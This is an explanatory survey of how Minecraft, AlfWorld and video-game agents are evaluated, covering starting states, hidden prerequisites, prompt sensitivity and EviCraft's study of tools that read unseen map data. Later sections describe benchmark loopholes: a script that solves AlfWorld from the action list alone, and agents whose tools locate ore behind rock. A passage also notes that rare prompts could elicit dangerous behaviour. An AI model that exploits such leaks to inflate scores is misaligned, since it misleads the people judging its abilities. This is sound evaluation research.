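GROOT, one of the agents in the MCU tests, takes its instructions from video. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed it so that an instruction could show how to do a task as well as the result. STEVE-1's clips last less than a second, too short to show someone digging three blocks down and then filling one back in. In GROOT, one network condenses a longer recording into a goal, and another acts on that goal.

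In their own tests, Cai and colleagues recorded every instruction video in a different biome from the one where GROOT had to act, so to succeed it had to carry the behaviour over to new surroundings. They compared agents on 30 tasks by asking players which of two recordings was better, then converted the answers into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. GROOT scored about 150 points above the best version of STEVE-1, which corresponds to winning 70% of comparisons. Three experienced human players scored far higher than GROOT.

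A high win rate doesn't mean that the agent usually completes the task. For the snow golem, the judges ranked an attempt that placed two of the right kinds of block above one that placed a single kind, though neither produced a golem. The paper also illustrates some of GROOT's skills with their success rates and notes that the selection is not exhaustive, as the STEVE-1 team did with its list. The successor, *GROOT-2* (2024), extends the test to 100 tasks.

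Zheng and colleagues tested GROOT, STEVE-1 and two versions of VPT on 35 tasks in simple mode, using 30 random seeds for each. One VPT version had learned by imitating early-game play, and the other was trained further with rewards for obtaining diamonds. GROOT received a video as its prompt, STEVE-1 received a sentence, and both VPT versions received no prompt. The table shows task progress for some of the tasks.

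| Task | GROOT | STEVE-1 | VPT (imitation) | VPT (diamond rewards) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Mine dirt | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Mine diamond ore | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Mine a diamond from scratch | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Sleep in a bed | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Craft a cake | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Build a snow golem | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
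| Make a crafting table | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Make a crafting table from scratch | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Over the 30 atomic tasks, GROOT averages 0.51, STEVE-1 0.44, the imitating VPT 0.38 and the diamond VPT 0.33. These averages are calculated from the individual scores, because the paper's category averages don't match those scores. The order depends on which tasks are included. With more crafting tasks and fewer building tasks, for example, STEVE-1 would rank above GROOT.

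The VPT agent trained by imitation is a useful baseline because it doesn't know the task. Its average score of 0.38 shows how much progress an agent can make from these starts without that knowledge. It matches GROOT at exploring and beats STEVE-1 at sleeping in a bed. GROOT's 0.65 on the snow golem task, where this VPT scored zero, is therefore much stronger evidence that GROOT follows instructions than its 0.90 for exploring.

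The team also ran GROOT on hard versions of six tasks, with ten seeds for each version. Its average progress fell from 0.50 on the simple versions to 0.36 on the hard ones. The largest drop was for sleeping in a bed, from 0.85 to 0.50. The simple version has a bed directly in front of the agent on an empty plain, so the agent only has to recognise it and right-click. In the hard version, the agent and the bed are inside a house, where GROOT sometimes clicked on a chest or walked out of the door.

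A list like the one for STEVE-1 might have given the precondition for this task as "a bed nearby". That is accurate, and both starts satisfy it, but it leaves out something that affects whether GROOT succeeds. The failures suggest that GROOT succeeded on the plain partly because there was nothing else to click on.

Progress on fighting skeletons fell from 0.56 to 0.30, although Zheng and colleagues mention it among the tasks that stayed relatively stable. Progress on mining iron ore rose slightly, from 0.56 to 0.60. With ten seeds per version, a change that small could easily be due to chance.

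Starting conditions can also affect which agent looks better. On a standard set of 100 MCU tasks, STEVE-1 averaged 31.4% progress in simple mode, and the imitation-trained version of VPT averaged 29.1%. In hard mode, STEVE-1's small lead nearly disappeared, with averages of 23.1% and 23.0%.

Varied starts matter for training too. In a separate experiment, the team trained agents to hunt sheep from a limited number of starting states, then tested them across the full range. The states differed in equipment, biome, number of sheep and distance to them. Agents trained on few states did well on those and poorly elsewhere, and it took about 10 million training states to close the gap. Even then, the agents failed to look around for sheep that appeared behind them. A test that always put the sheep in front would not have revealed this weakness.

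### Whose distribution is it?

Zheng and colleagues want the generated starts to resemble real play. The variety helps, but the instruction to supply everything works against this aim. In the example for fighting a zombie, the agent has a full set of diamond armour, a diamond sword, 64 blocks of TNT and an effect that lets it see in the dark. The example for "find a panda" creates a panda three blocks away, whereas players usually have to search for one.

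MCU's starts are therefore closer to a sample of situations where the task is ready to begin. This is sensible, since an agent can't show that it can mine iron if it spends the whole attempt looking for some. But an average over these starts doesn't measure how often the agent would succeed if a player typed the same request at an arbitrary moment in a game. The average also depends on which scenes GPT-4o tends to generate. If it often puts sheep on plains, plains count for more, even though nobody chose that weight.

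No single distribution of starting conditions is natural for every purpose. A beginner starts with an empty inventory, while someone who asks an agent to mine diamonds may already have a base full of tools. The labels "simple" and "hard" don't indicate which start is more typical. Players usually keep their beds indoors, so the hard version of the bed task is probably closer to ordinary play.

The game's own world generator can provide the variety instead. In *OpenHA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared agents that represent actions differently. They objected that automatically generated tasks, including MCU's, "cannot guarantee a fair and stable success rate". They designed and checked their own tasks by hand and report results on more than 800. They ran each task at least three times, with new world seeds and spawn points, and ran 30 of the tasks more than ten times each.

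STEVE-1 succeeded in 8.0% of attempts at tasks that involve moving around and physically interacting with the world, VPT in 6.0%, and Wang and colleagues' own agent, OpenHA, in about 30%. Wang and colleagues attribute the older agents' low scores to the narrow range of tasks on which earlier teams had trained and tested them. That is plausible, but the new benchmark changed the starting conditions as well as the tasks, so we can't tell from the scores how much each change mattered. The scores also aren't comparable with STEVE-1's 31.4% in MCU, which measures progress on different tasks.

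Three runs per task are enough for an average over hundreds of tasks but not for a claim about any one of them. The average also hides large differences between tasks. One of the team's agents succeeded in 11.3% of attempts across the first group of tasks, but in 95% of its attempts to chop down trees.

Random spawn points remove GPT-4o's biases but favour whatever terrain is common in Minecraft, whether or not anyone would ask an agent to work there. The requests also need a source. *MineNPC-Task* (2026) takes its tasks from goals that came up while experts played alongside an agent, which brings the mix of requests closer to real use, at least for experts.

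### Tasks with steps left out

In most MCU tasks, the agent begins with whatever the goal requires. MineExplorer, a 2026 benchmark that builds on MCU's collection, tests whether an agent can work out for itself that something is missing. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MineExplorer*, define a task as four things:

τ = (q, s₀, G, M)

Here q is the instruction, s₀ the starting state, G the dependency graph and M a set of milestone checks. The graph has one point for each atomic task and an arrow from each task to any that must come after it. The instruction need not mention every task in the graph. If q is a request for iron ore and the agent has no pickaxe, the graph will contain "make a pickaxe" with an arrow to "mine iron ore", but the agent sees only the request for ore. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), a study of agents that build devices in Minecraft,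 also includes the starting state in its definition of a task. Changing the start therefore creates a different task, whereas in MCU it creates another instance of the same task.

The benchmark counts a step as a hidden prerequisite only if the goal requires it and the instruction doesn't state it. For example, preparing a tool counts, but walking to something in plain view doesn't.

An agent might also miss a step because it doesn't know Minecraft's rules. To try to rule this out, Ju and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, discard tasks that a person who had never played the game couldn't work out. It kept mining ore but discarded crafting a piston, because people can't learn the recipe from everyday life. This left 1,497 of the 3,382 MCU tasks.

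A team of five Opus 4.6 agents, each with a separate job, then built the scenes. One agent picked up to four tasks that fit together and wrote the instruction. Another designed the scene and looked at it in the game. The other three wrote the milestone checks, looked for steps that needed special knowledge of Minecraft, and checked that the graph made sense.

Human annotators reviewed all 1,039 results and accepted 813, or 78%. When a single agent did the whole job, they accepted only 44%. These scenes are more complicated than most of MCU's, so these rates don't apply directly to MCU, but they are a reason to be wary of starting states that only a language model and a simulator have checked.

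MineExplorer uses simple rules to decide whether an agent has reached a milestone. An item milestone is met when the item is in the agent's inventory, and a kill milestone is met when no animals of that kind remain inside a large box around the scene. By default, a target counts as found when the agent is within 16 blocks of it and roughly facing it. The designers aimed to keep everything within about 20 blocks of the start, so an agent could sometimes "find" a target by turning around. MineExplorer therefore tests exploration in a small area, and an agent that does well on it might still struggle to find a village in an ordinary Minecraft world.

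### From one step to four

Each attempt lasted up to three minutes, or 1,800 steps. The models saw images of the game, including up to 20 past frames, and replied with a short thought and a keyboard or mouse action. The table gives the share of tasks in which they reached the final goal.

| Model | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps | All multi-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7% | 32.7% | 20.7% | 12.3% | 23.9% |
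| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.2% | 28.7% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 19.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 10.2% | 8.3% | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 27.3% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so the figures shouldn't be read as the current limit of what AI can do in such scenes. The steep drop from one-step to multi-step tasks is still worth examining.

Success rates fall on longer chains partly because the agent has to complete every step. If Opus 4.6 had kept its single-step success rate of 77.7% on each step, independently of the others, it would have completed two steps in a row 60% of the time and four steps 36% of the time. It actually did so 33% and 12% of the time. Its results on two, three and four steps all imply a success rate of 57% to 59% per step. On this rough calculation, a step in a chain was harder than a step on its own, but the third and fourth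 steps were no harder than the second.

Hidden prerequisites are one possible reason for the drop from 77.7% to 23.9%. However, multi-step tasks also require more travel and more actions, and Ju and colleagues didn't report a comparison in which the instruction spelled out every step. Some multi-step tasks also leave little unstated. In one of their examples, the agent has to find blue concrete powder, then locate brown concrete powder nearby and mine some. As they describe it, the instruction already contains both steps. They found that Opus 4.6 missed milestones most often because it failed to navigate to the target, while mistaking the goal accounted for only about a tenth of the failures. The drop therefore doesn't measure how badly the model infers missing steps.

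The step limit doesn't explain the drop either. When Opus 4.6 completed a multi-step task, it used an average of 107 of the 1,800 steps allowed, and most attempts that didn't succeed early never succeeded.

The number of past frames shown to the model is part of the interface, and it had a large effect on the success rate. Opus 4.6 completed 23.0% of all 813 tasks with one frame and 41.1% with 20. With 50 frames the rate fell to 37.6%, perhaps because the old images were a distraction.

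The prompt may also have mattered. It urged models to sprint in open areas, and its sample replies were mostly about looking for a cave. This advice is reasonable in a large world, but in a scene about 20 blocks across it could send an agent past its target. In one failed attempt, Opus 4.6 tried to mine coal two seconds after the start, didn't collect any, left the area and got lost. Whether different advice would have helped is unknown.

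Opus 4.6 built the test scenes and then came first in them, and the annotators watched its attempts while deciding which scenes were acceptable. Ju and colleagues argue that fixed milestone rules and human review limit any advantage this gave it. Those safeguards make the scoring fairer, but Opus 4.6 may still have designed scenes that suit it.

### A formula for difficulty

The number of steps is a crude guide to difficulty, so Ju and colleagues also calculate a score from the dependency graph. They list 14 capabilities: five kinds of perception, three kinds of reasoning and six actions, such as moving or crafting. A language model marks which of them each atomic task needs. The difficulty is then

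d(τ) = ‖ΦᵀB‖ / √(|V| · |C|)

where |V| is the number of atomic tasks and |C| the number of capabilities, here 14. Φ is a table with a row for each task and a column for each capability, containing 1 if the task needs that capability and 0 if not. B records prerequisites. Its entry in row i and column j is 1 if task j requires task i, directly or through other tasks, and every task counts as requiring itself.

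Multiplying the two gives, for each task, how many times each capability comes up in that task and everything it depends on. The double bars mean squaring all these counts, adding them up and taking the square root.

Suppose two tasks each need three capabilities that the other doesn't. If the tasks are independent, each has three counts of 1, so the squares add up to 6 and the difficulty is √6 / √(2 × 14) ≈ 0.46. If the second task requires the first, the first still contributes 3, but the second contributes 6 because it also takes on the first task's three capabilities. The total is 9, and the difficulty rises to √9 / √28 ≈ 0.57.

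| Tasks | Sum of squares | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One task that needs three capabilities | 3 | √(3/14) ≈ 0.46 |
| Two independent tasks, three different capabilities each | 6 | √(6/28) ≈ 0.46 |
| The same two tasks, but the second requires the first | 9 | √(9/28) ≈ 0.57 |
| The second requires the first, and both need the same three capabilities | 15 | √(15/28) ≈ 0.73 |

The first two rows show that adding an independent task of the same kind doesn't change the score, although completing both is surely harder than completing one. Ju and colleagues say that a task becomes harder when it requires more diverse capabilities, but in the last row the pair that draws on only three capabilities scores higher than the pair that draws on six. This is because a capability that comes up twice counts as 2, which is then squared, so repeating a capability raises the score more than adding a new one.

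The score is still useful for sorting tasks, since the success rate of most of the models fell by around half between the easiest and the hardest tasks. But the score leaves out most of the conditions that decide whether a particular attempt succeeds. Neither the distance to the ore nor a chest next to the bed affects d. The formula also treats prerequisites the same whether or not the instruction states them, because they look the same in the graph.

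### Supplied, stated and hidden prerequisites

MCU and MineExplorer can both include the task of mining iron ore, but one may provide the pickaxe while the other leaves the agent to work out that it needs one. A tester could also tell the agent to make the pickaxe. The table shows how a tester could set up all three versions.

| Prerequisite | At the start | Instruction | What the agent has to do |
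|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied | A stone pickaxe, with ore nearby | "Mine iron ore" | Use the pickaxe on the right block |
| Stated | Materials for a pickaxe, with ore nearby | "Make a stone pickaxe, then mine iron ore" | Also make the pickaxe |
| Hidden | Materials for a pickaxe, with ore nearby | "Mine iron ore" | Also work out that it needs a pickaxe |

The supplied and hidden versions differ only in the starting state, and the stated and hidden versions differ only in the instruction, so running all three would help a tester locate the problem. For example, an agent might succeed 90% of the time with the pickaxe supplied, 60% with the step stated and 20% with it hidden. Having to make the pickaxe would then lower its success rate by 30 percentage points, and having to think of that step would lower it by another 40. A tester who ran only the hidden version would see the 20% and might conclude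 that the agent is bad at mining.

STEVE-1's list mostly covers prerequisites that are given to the agent, such as logs for making planks. Prompt chaining states the prerequisites one at a time. An agent that does well in either case can be useful to a person who knows the game, but someone who doesn't know that iron requires a pickaxe needs an agent that can handle tasks whose prerequisites are unstated.

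The three versions do not always run from easiest to hardest. In the MCU results, the VPT agent trained with diamond rewards made more progress on crafting a table from scratch (0.90) than with the materials supplied (0.50). It also scored 0.50 on mining a diamond from scratch but only 0.15 when the diamond ore was ready to mine. Part of the reason may be that longer tasks have more intermediate steps to score. The agent had probably also learned a routine that begins with cutting wood, and it may have started that routine even with the diamonds in front of it. Giving an agent more at the start can therefore make a task harder if the starting state is unfamiliar.

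Stating the steps can also hurt an agent's performance. STEVE-1 did worse on MCU's combined tasks, and Zheng and colleagues suspect this is because it relies on short prompts and their longer instructions were unlike those it was trained on. A fair test of stated steps for such an agent might give them one at a time.

An agent that can talk can also ask when something is missing. Some tasks in *MineNPC-Task* leave out a detail that the agent is meant to settle with a brief question. In MineExplorer nobody answers, so asking would only use up time.

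When an agent must meet every prerequisite itself, an early failure can prevent a test from showing how it would do on later tasks. *MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents improve with experience, and reset the world and inventory before each final test so that a later success wouldn't come from a leftover tool or a favourable location. Over 12 chains of tasks, STEVE-1 passed 8.4% of the planned stages, while an agent that did nothing passed 1.5%. But many chains ended when an agent failed to collect wood or craft an early item, and the score counts every unreached stage as a failure. The 8.4% therefore doesn't show how STEVE-1 would do at the later stages. A tester would have to start it at those stages, with the wood already in its inventory, to measure that.

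## Household and game agents under different prompts

A language model can act in a simulated world if a program describes the surroundings to it and carries out the commands the model writes. The prompt usually contains much more than the request, such as advice, examples of finished tasks and a list of commands. Researchers have rewritten these parts while keeping the model and the tasks fixed, which shows how much of a score comes from the prompt.

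### What a ReAct prompt contains

Many of these tests use AlfWorld, a text game set in a household. It has six types of task: putting an object somewhere, doing the same with two objects, cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it away (three types), and examining an object under a lamp. The model writes commands such as "go to cabinet 2". The game shows what a cabinet holds only after the model goes there, so most tasks begin with a search.

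ReAct is a prompting method from 2022. A ReAct prompt for AlfWorld opens with a sentence of instruction, followed by two worked examples and then the new task. Each example is a full record of a completed task, with thoughts between the commands, such as that a spray bottle is probably in a cabinet. The model can also write its own thoughts, and the game replies "OK". Both examples are of the same type as the new task, so a model that has to heat an egg first reads two records of heating something.

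Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested which of these parts mattered. They altered only the examples and ran four models, the two GPT-3.5 models on 134 tasks and the other two on 60. The table shows the success rates for some of the alterations.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
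|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Thoughts replaced by a placebo | 30.0% | 41.0% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| Failed commands added | 43.3% | 47.0% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| Objects and places renamed | 1.6% | 47.6% | 13.3% | 50.0% |
| One example from another task type | 28.3% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 60.0% |
| Both examples from another task type | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0.0% | 6.6% |

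The placebo was a stock phrase, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step". It contains no information about the household, yet the three OpenAI models did about as well with it as with the original thoughts, or better. Verma and colleagues concluded that the content of the thoughts has little influence. Claude 3 Opus was an exception, completing 18 of its 60 tasks with the placebo compared with 34 with the original thoughts. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

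The choice of examples mattered far more. When both came from another type of task, every model's success rate fell below 7%. With one matching example, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus stayed at their original level, but GPT-3.5 Instruct lost more than half of its successes. The renaming test made 36 substitutions in the examples, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", but left the game's wording unchanged. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell almost to zero, while GPT-3.5 Instruct's rose slightly.

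Verma and colleagues took these results as evidence that the models were imitating the examples rather than reasoning. Part of the drop may have occurred because the models weren't shown the commands they needed. The standard opening sentence doesn't list the commands, so a model also depends on the examples to learn what it can type. For heating tasks, the team substituted examples of putting an object somewhere, which don't need a heating command. But missing commands can't explain the whole drop. When GPT-3.5 Instruct received examples of placing one object and had to place two, its success rate fell from 52% to 9%, although the longer task mostly repeats the same commands.

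### Newer models in the same household

A year later, the same team extended the study in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) by adding a prompt whose examples had no thoughts. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 completed 70.0% of the tasks with this prompt, 26.7% with ReAct, and 3.3% when both examples came from another task type. Claude 3 Opus did worse without thoughts (43.3%) than with them (56.6%). So did PaLM, the Google model in the original ReAct experiments, which had scored 45% without thoughts and 71% with them. Comparing models with a single prompt therefore partly measures which model the prompt suits.

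GPT-4o, a newer model, scored zero under every prompt. It tended to explain why its last command had failed or to justify the next one before giving it, but the game accepts only bare commands. Bhambri and colleagues decided against writing a program to extract the commands, because the other models had no such help. That treats the models equally, but the zeros are almost no evidence of whether GPT-4o could do a household task such as finding a soap bottle.

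Newer models had the same problem. In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 got stuck in loops of malformed commands under ReAct, and the results table lists them as "N/A" instead of zero. "N/A" is the better choice, since Gemini 2.5 Flash completed at least 90% of tasks of several types with the paper's own planning method. Qwen3-235B wrote valid commands under ReAct and completed 96% of the simple placing tasks and 38% of the cooling tasks. The paper's method raised both to 100%, but it changes more than the prompt's wording, so the gain isn't purely an effect of the prompt.

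*Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct succeeded on 95.8% of simple placing tasks, 69.6% of heating tasks and 0% of cleaning tasks. The cleaning result is strange because cleaning an object takes much the same steps as heating one, at a sink instead of a microwave. A gap this wide seems more likely to come from trouble with a command than from not knowing how to clean, though success rates alone can't show which.

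These 2026 experiments compare planning methods and don't repeat the changes to the examples, so they don't measure how much newer models still depend on matching examples. They do show that the label "ReAct on AlfWorld" doesn't fully specify a test. Some teams also list the valid commands for the agent at every step, which changes success rates in AlfWorld and a similar game by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, according to *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (2025).

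A list of currently available actions can reveal where objects are. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, point out that the list includes "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" only when the bowl is there. They wrote a simple script that searches places in a fixed order and reads only the list, and it solved all 134 of the games that AlfWorld reserves for testing. The best language model they tested, a small one trained on AlfWorld by reinforcement learning, solved 91.8% of the games normally and still 74.6% when they blanked out every description of the surroundings.

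Chen and Chen also added a single hint to the request, naming a place where the object might be. The trained agent went to that place first in every game. A true hint raised its success rate to 99.3%, and a false one lowered it to 64.9%, so its performance still depended on the prompt after training.

### Six video games, with and without help

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) tests language models on six well-known games, two of which involve an embodied agent. In *Super Mario Bros.* and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the model steers a character through a space. In Tetris, 2048 and Candy Crush, it has no body and rearranges pieces on a board. In *Ace Attorney*, it plays a defence lawyer, but its task is to question witnesses and present evidence, so this isn't an embodied test either. All six games have fixed goals, which makes them less open-ended than Minecraft.

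The benchmark has two optional modules that help the model, and they change the interface as well as the prompt. The perception module replaces or supplements the picture with text, such as "Box at (2,3)". For the board games, this text comes from the game's internal data. The memory module supplies recent moves and a written reflection on what went wrong. OpenAI's o3 writes the reflections, so a weaker model gets advice from a stronger one.

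The share of runs that beat random play rose from 60% without them to 86.7% with them. The table shows average scores for some of the 13 models. Newer models have since overtaken all 13.

| Model | Sokoban, no modules | Sokoban, modules | Candy Crush, no modules | Candy Crush, modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 106 | 647 |
| o4-mini | 1.3 | 5.3 | 111 | 487 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 4.3 | 177 | 416 |
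| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0 | 2.3 | 126 | 484 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 59 | 147 |

In Sokoban, the modules raised the models' scores without changing their ranking. In Candy Crush, among the ten models tested with and without the modules, adding them moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and o3 from fourth to first. The Candy Crush ranking without modules was unreliable, though, because random play scores 117 and varies by about 50 from run to run. o3's Candy Crush scores also come from single runs.

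The module that helped more depended on the game. In Sokoban, o4-mini scored 1.3 with or without the memory module, but 5.3 with the perception module. In 2048, GPT-4o's score rose from 70 to 107 with memory alone, but only to 73 with perception alone.

The designers standardise the wording in two stages. People first write a prompt that gives the recent moves and their rewards, the latest reflection, and the current state of the game in a fixed format. A program called DSPy then has five language models propose revisions over up to 20 rounds, and keeps the prompt with the highest average score across the models under test. *Are Large Vision Language Models Good Game Players?* (2025) takes a simpler approach and treats a game's rules as a uniform prompt for every model, although the rules can also be worded in many ways.

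To test the procedure, two graduate students each wrote a prompt for 2048, and the program optimised both. Three models played three runs with each version.

| Model | Students' prompts | Gap | Optimised prompts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,697 and 1,479 | 219 | 1,746 and 1,601 | 145 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,624 and 2,235 | 389 | 2,786 and 2,928 | 142 |
| o4-mini | 4,432 and 3,680 | 752 | 3,851 and 4,320 | 469 |

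The gaps shrank by between 34% and 64%, which *lmgame-Bench* presents as evidence that the procedure works. But every gap, before and after, is smaller than the standard deviation between runs with the same prompt. For o4-mini, that deviation was around 1,000 points with the students' prompts. Three runs are too few to show that the students' prompts differed in their effect on scores, or that the program brought them closer together. The ranking of the three models was the same with all four prompts. The perception and memory modules clearly matter in this game, but there is no good evidence that competent rewording matters much.

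### Best, average and combined scores

A tester who has results for several prompts must decide which number to publish. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) studied this in *State of What Art?*, using 20 language models and 39 tasks, such as naming a word that lacks a given letter. For two of the three task collections, they generated about 200 paraphrases of each instruction. No wording was best for every model. On average, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's score by 28 percentage points and raised that of a larger model in the same family by 46.

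They propose three summaries. The best score is the highest that the model achieves with any single prompt, and the average is the mean over all of them. The third combines the two:

saturation = 1 − (best − average)

combined score = best × saturation

Saturation is 1 when every prompt works equally well, and it falls as the best prompt pulls away from the rest. Suppose an agent succeeds 20%, 50% and 80% of the time with three prompts, and another succeeds 60% of the time with each:

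| Success rates | Best | Average | Saturation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 50%, 80% | 80% | 50% | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 | 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 |
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 60% | 60% | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.60 × 1 = 0.60 |

The uneven agent has the higher best score but does worse on the other two measures. Such reversals happen in practice. On a task about rhyming words, two models tied for the highest best score, 0.74, but averaged only 0.17 and 0.15.

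Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the combined score for choosing a model to serve many applications. But a combined score of 0.56 isn't the probability of anything, and the score can fall when an agent improves. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time with one prompt and never with 99 others averages 0.8%, so its combined score is 0.80 × (1 − 0.792) ≈ 0.17. If it succeeded only half the time with the one good prompt, its combined score would rise to 0.50 × (1 − 0.495) ≈ 0.25, although it would do no better with any other prompt.

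Their tasks each needed one short answer. Agents may be more sensitive to phrasing, since a misread instruction can affect every later action. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) makes this point and sets out to test agents with 29 kinds of paraphrase.

### Which figure represents capability?

The best score across prompts shows what someone could get the agent to do. It is useful to a company that will write one prompt, test it and build it into a product. It is also useful to anyone worried about misuse, because if one prompt in a hundred gets the agent to do something dangerous, a determined person may find that prompt.

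The strongest objection is that a good enough prompt can do the agent's work for it. Chen and Chen's true hint revealed where to look, so the 99.3% partly measures what the hint's writer knew. At the extreme, a prompt could list every command for the agent to copy. Trying more prompts can also only raise the best score, and choosing the highest of many noisy results inflates it further. A fair best score therefore requires testers to limit what a prompt may reveal and to report how many prompts they tried.

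The average result across wordings is closer to what an ordinary user will get than the best result is. People don't test many wordings before asking an agent to wash a cup, and the best one may be impossible to guess. In *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026), a robot-control model succeeded 100% of the time when told to "fire up the stove" and 6% when told to "turn on the stove". STEVE-1's long prompt for collecting dirt was also an unusual thing to type.

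An average over prompts describes ordinary users only if the prompts resemble theirs, and testers rarely know what users write. Bhambri and colleagues report AlfWorld results on 14 prompts for both the June 2023 GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. With the prompts weighted equally, GPT-4 averages 33% and Claude 44%. GPT-4 has the higher best score, 70% against 60%, though with 60 tasks each that difference could be chance. Several of the prompts are deliberate sabotage, such as those with mismatched examples, and users are unlikely to write them by accident. If most users wrote examples without thoughts, weighting the prompts by use would give GPT-4 the higher average too.

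Users also try again when a request fails, which a plain average ignores. Picking one of the invented agent's three prompts at random succeeds half the time, but trying all three in turn succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2) = 92%, compared with 80% for the best single prompt. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that a failure does no lasting harm. In Sokoban the calculation would fail unless the player could restart, because one wrong push can leave a box permanently stuck.

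## EviCraft: what an agent's tools know about the world

In AlfWorld, the list of valid commands revealed where objects were, and anyone who read the prompt could notice it. In Minecraft, a similar leak can occur without appearing in the prompt. When an agent calls a ready-made command such as "mine diamond ore", the program behind the command may look up the nearest diamond in the game's map data and walk the agent there. Because the model never receives the map, a transcript of everything it read and wrote would not show that the program, rather than the agent's own exploration, had found the diamond.

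### How a command finds unseen ore

A Minecraft server sends each player's computer the surrounding map in chunks, columns that run from the bottom of the world to the top. These data normally include every block, even the buried ones. The game draws only the visible surfaces, but the rest is in the computer's memory, and cheats called X-ray mods display it. Some server owners respond by sending false data. *Configuring Anti-Xray*, a guide by stonar96 to the server software Paper, describes one setting that replaces fully buried ores with fake stone and another that fills the ground with fake ores.

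A program that connects to the server as a player receives the same data. Many Minecraft agents are built on PrismarineJS's *Mineflayer*, an open-source library for writing such programs. Its feature list includes "Milliseconds to find any block". The search function looks through the loaded chunks for a given block type and returns coordinates without checking whether the player can see the block. A mining command can then plan a route to those coordinates and dig.

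*EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the released code of several agents that work through such commands. Voyager, a 2023 agent that writes its own programs, uses this function to search up to 32 blocks away, and MineLand uses it to search up to 48 blocks away. The Gemini agents in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) could also detect blocks behind solid rock through Mineflayer, as can agents with the most powerful of the three interfaces compared in *LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026). VPT and Optimus-1 don't have this advantage, because a trained network has to find the target in images of the game.

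### Evidence closure

Yi and colleagues distinguish three ways facts about the world can enter an agent system. The system can put facts into the model's input automatically, such as a list of nearby blocks. The model can request them, for example by asking for the position of the nearest iron ore. Or a tool can read them while it carries out a command, and perhaps include them in its report.

They call a system evidence-closed if none of its decisions depends on facts for which the agent has no evidence. "Decisions" here includes the choices made inside tools, such as which block to mine and which route to take. To put this more exactly, let E be all the evidence the agent has gathered so far, and let x and x′ be two worlds that are both consistent with E. The system is evidence-closed if

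P(d | E, x) = P(d | E, x′)

for every decision d. If a diamond could be behind either of two walls and the agent has seen neither diamond, the probability that it digs left must be the same in both worlds. The condition applies only to decisions, so an agent that digs into unseen lava still burns.

The EviCraft software enforces this by running every tool itself and letting the tools choose targets and routes only from a store of admitted facts. The agent runs as a separate program and can access the world only through these tools. A tester can therefore change the rule for admitting facts while keeping the model, tools and worlds the same.

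Yi and colleagues compared two rules for which blocks the store contains. Under the perception-only rule, a block enters the store when the agent has a clear line of sight to it within 64 blocks, or when the agent touches or changes it. The store drops a block the agent hasn't seen for 20 seconds. The rule is otherwise generous, since the agent sees in all directions at once, even in the dark, and never mistakes one kind of block for another. Under the full-map rule, the store contains everything in the loaded chunks, as it would for a program that uses Mineflayer.

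EviCraft checked its software with short scripted scenes. In one, the agent saw a sheep, which was then hidden behind a wall and moved six blocks. When instructed to shear the sheep, the perception-only agent went to the old position and failed, while the full-map agent went straight to the new one. A perception-only agent should make that mistake, because it has no evidence that the sheep has moved.

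### The same worlds under both rules

The main experiment, published in November 2026, used six language models, ten worlds and five repetitions per world, giving 50 runs per model under each rule. In the Survival task, the agent starts with nothing and has an hour of game time to progress as far as possible towards opening the portal to the End, the game's final region. Its score is the value of the most advanced milestone it reaches: 10 for a log, 130 for an iron pickaxe, 150 for a diamond, 210 for entering the Nether (a dangerous underground dimension), and 300 for the open End portal. In the Discovery task, it has two hours to collect as many different types of item as possible. The game pauses while the model generates its response, so slow models lose no time.

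| Model | Survival, perception only | Survival, full map | Discovery, perception only | Discovery, full map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 154.4 | 198.0 | 136.8 | 171.9 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 139.6 | 176.8 | 118.7 | 132.6 |
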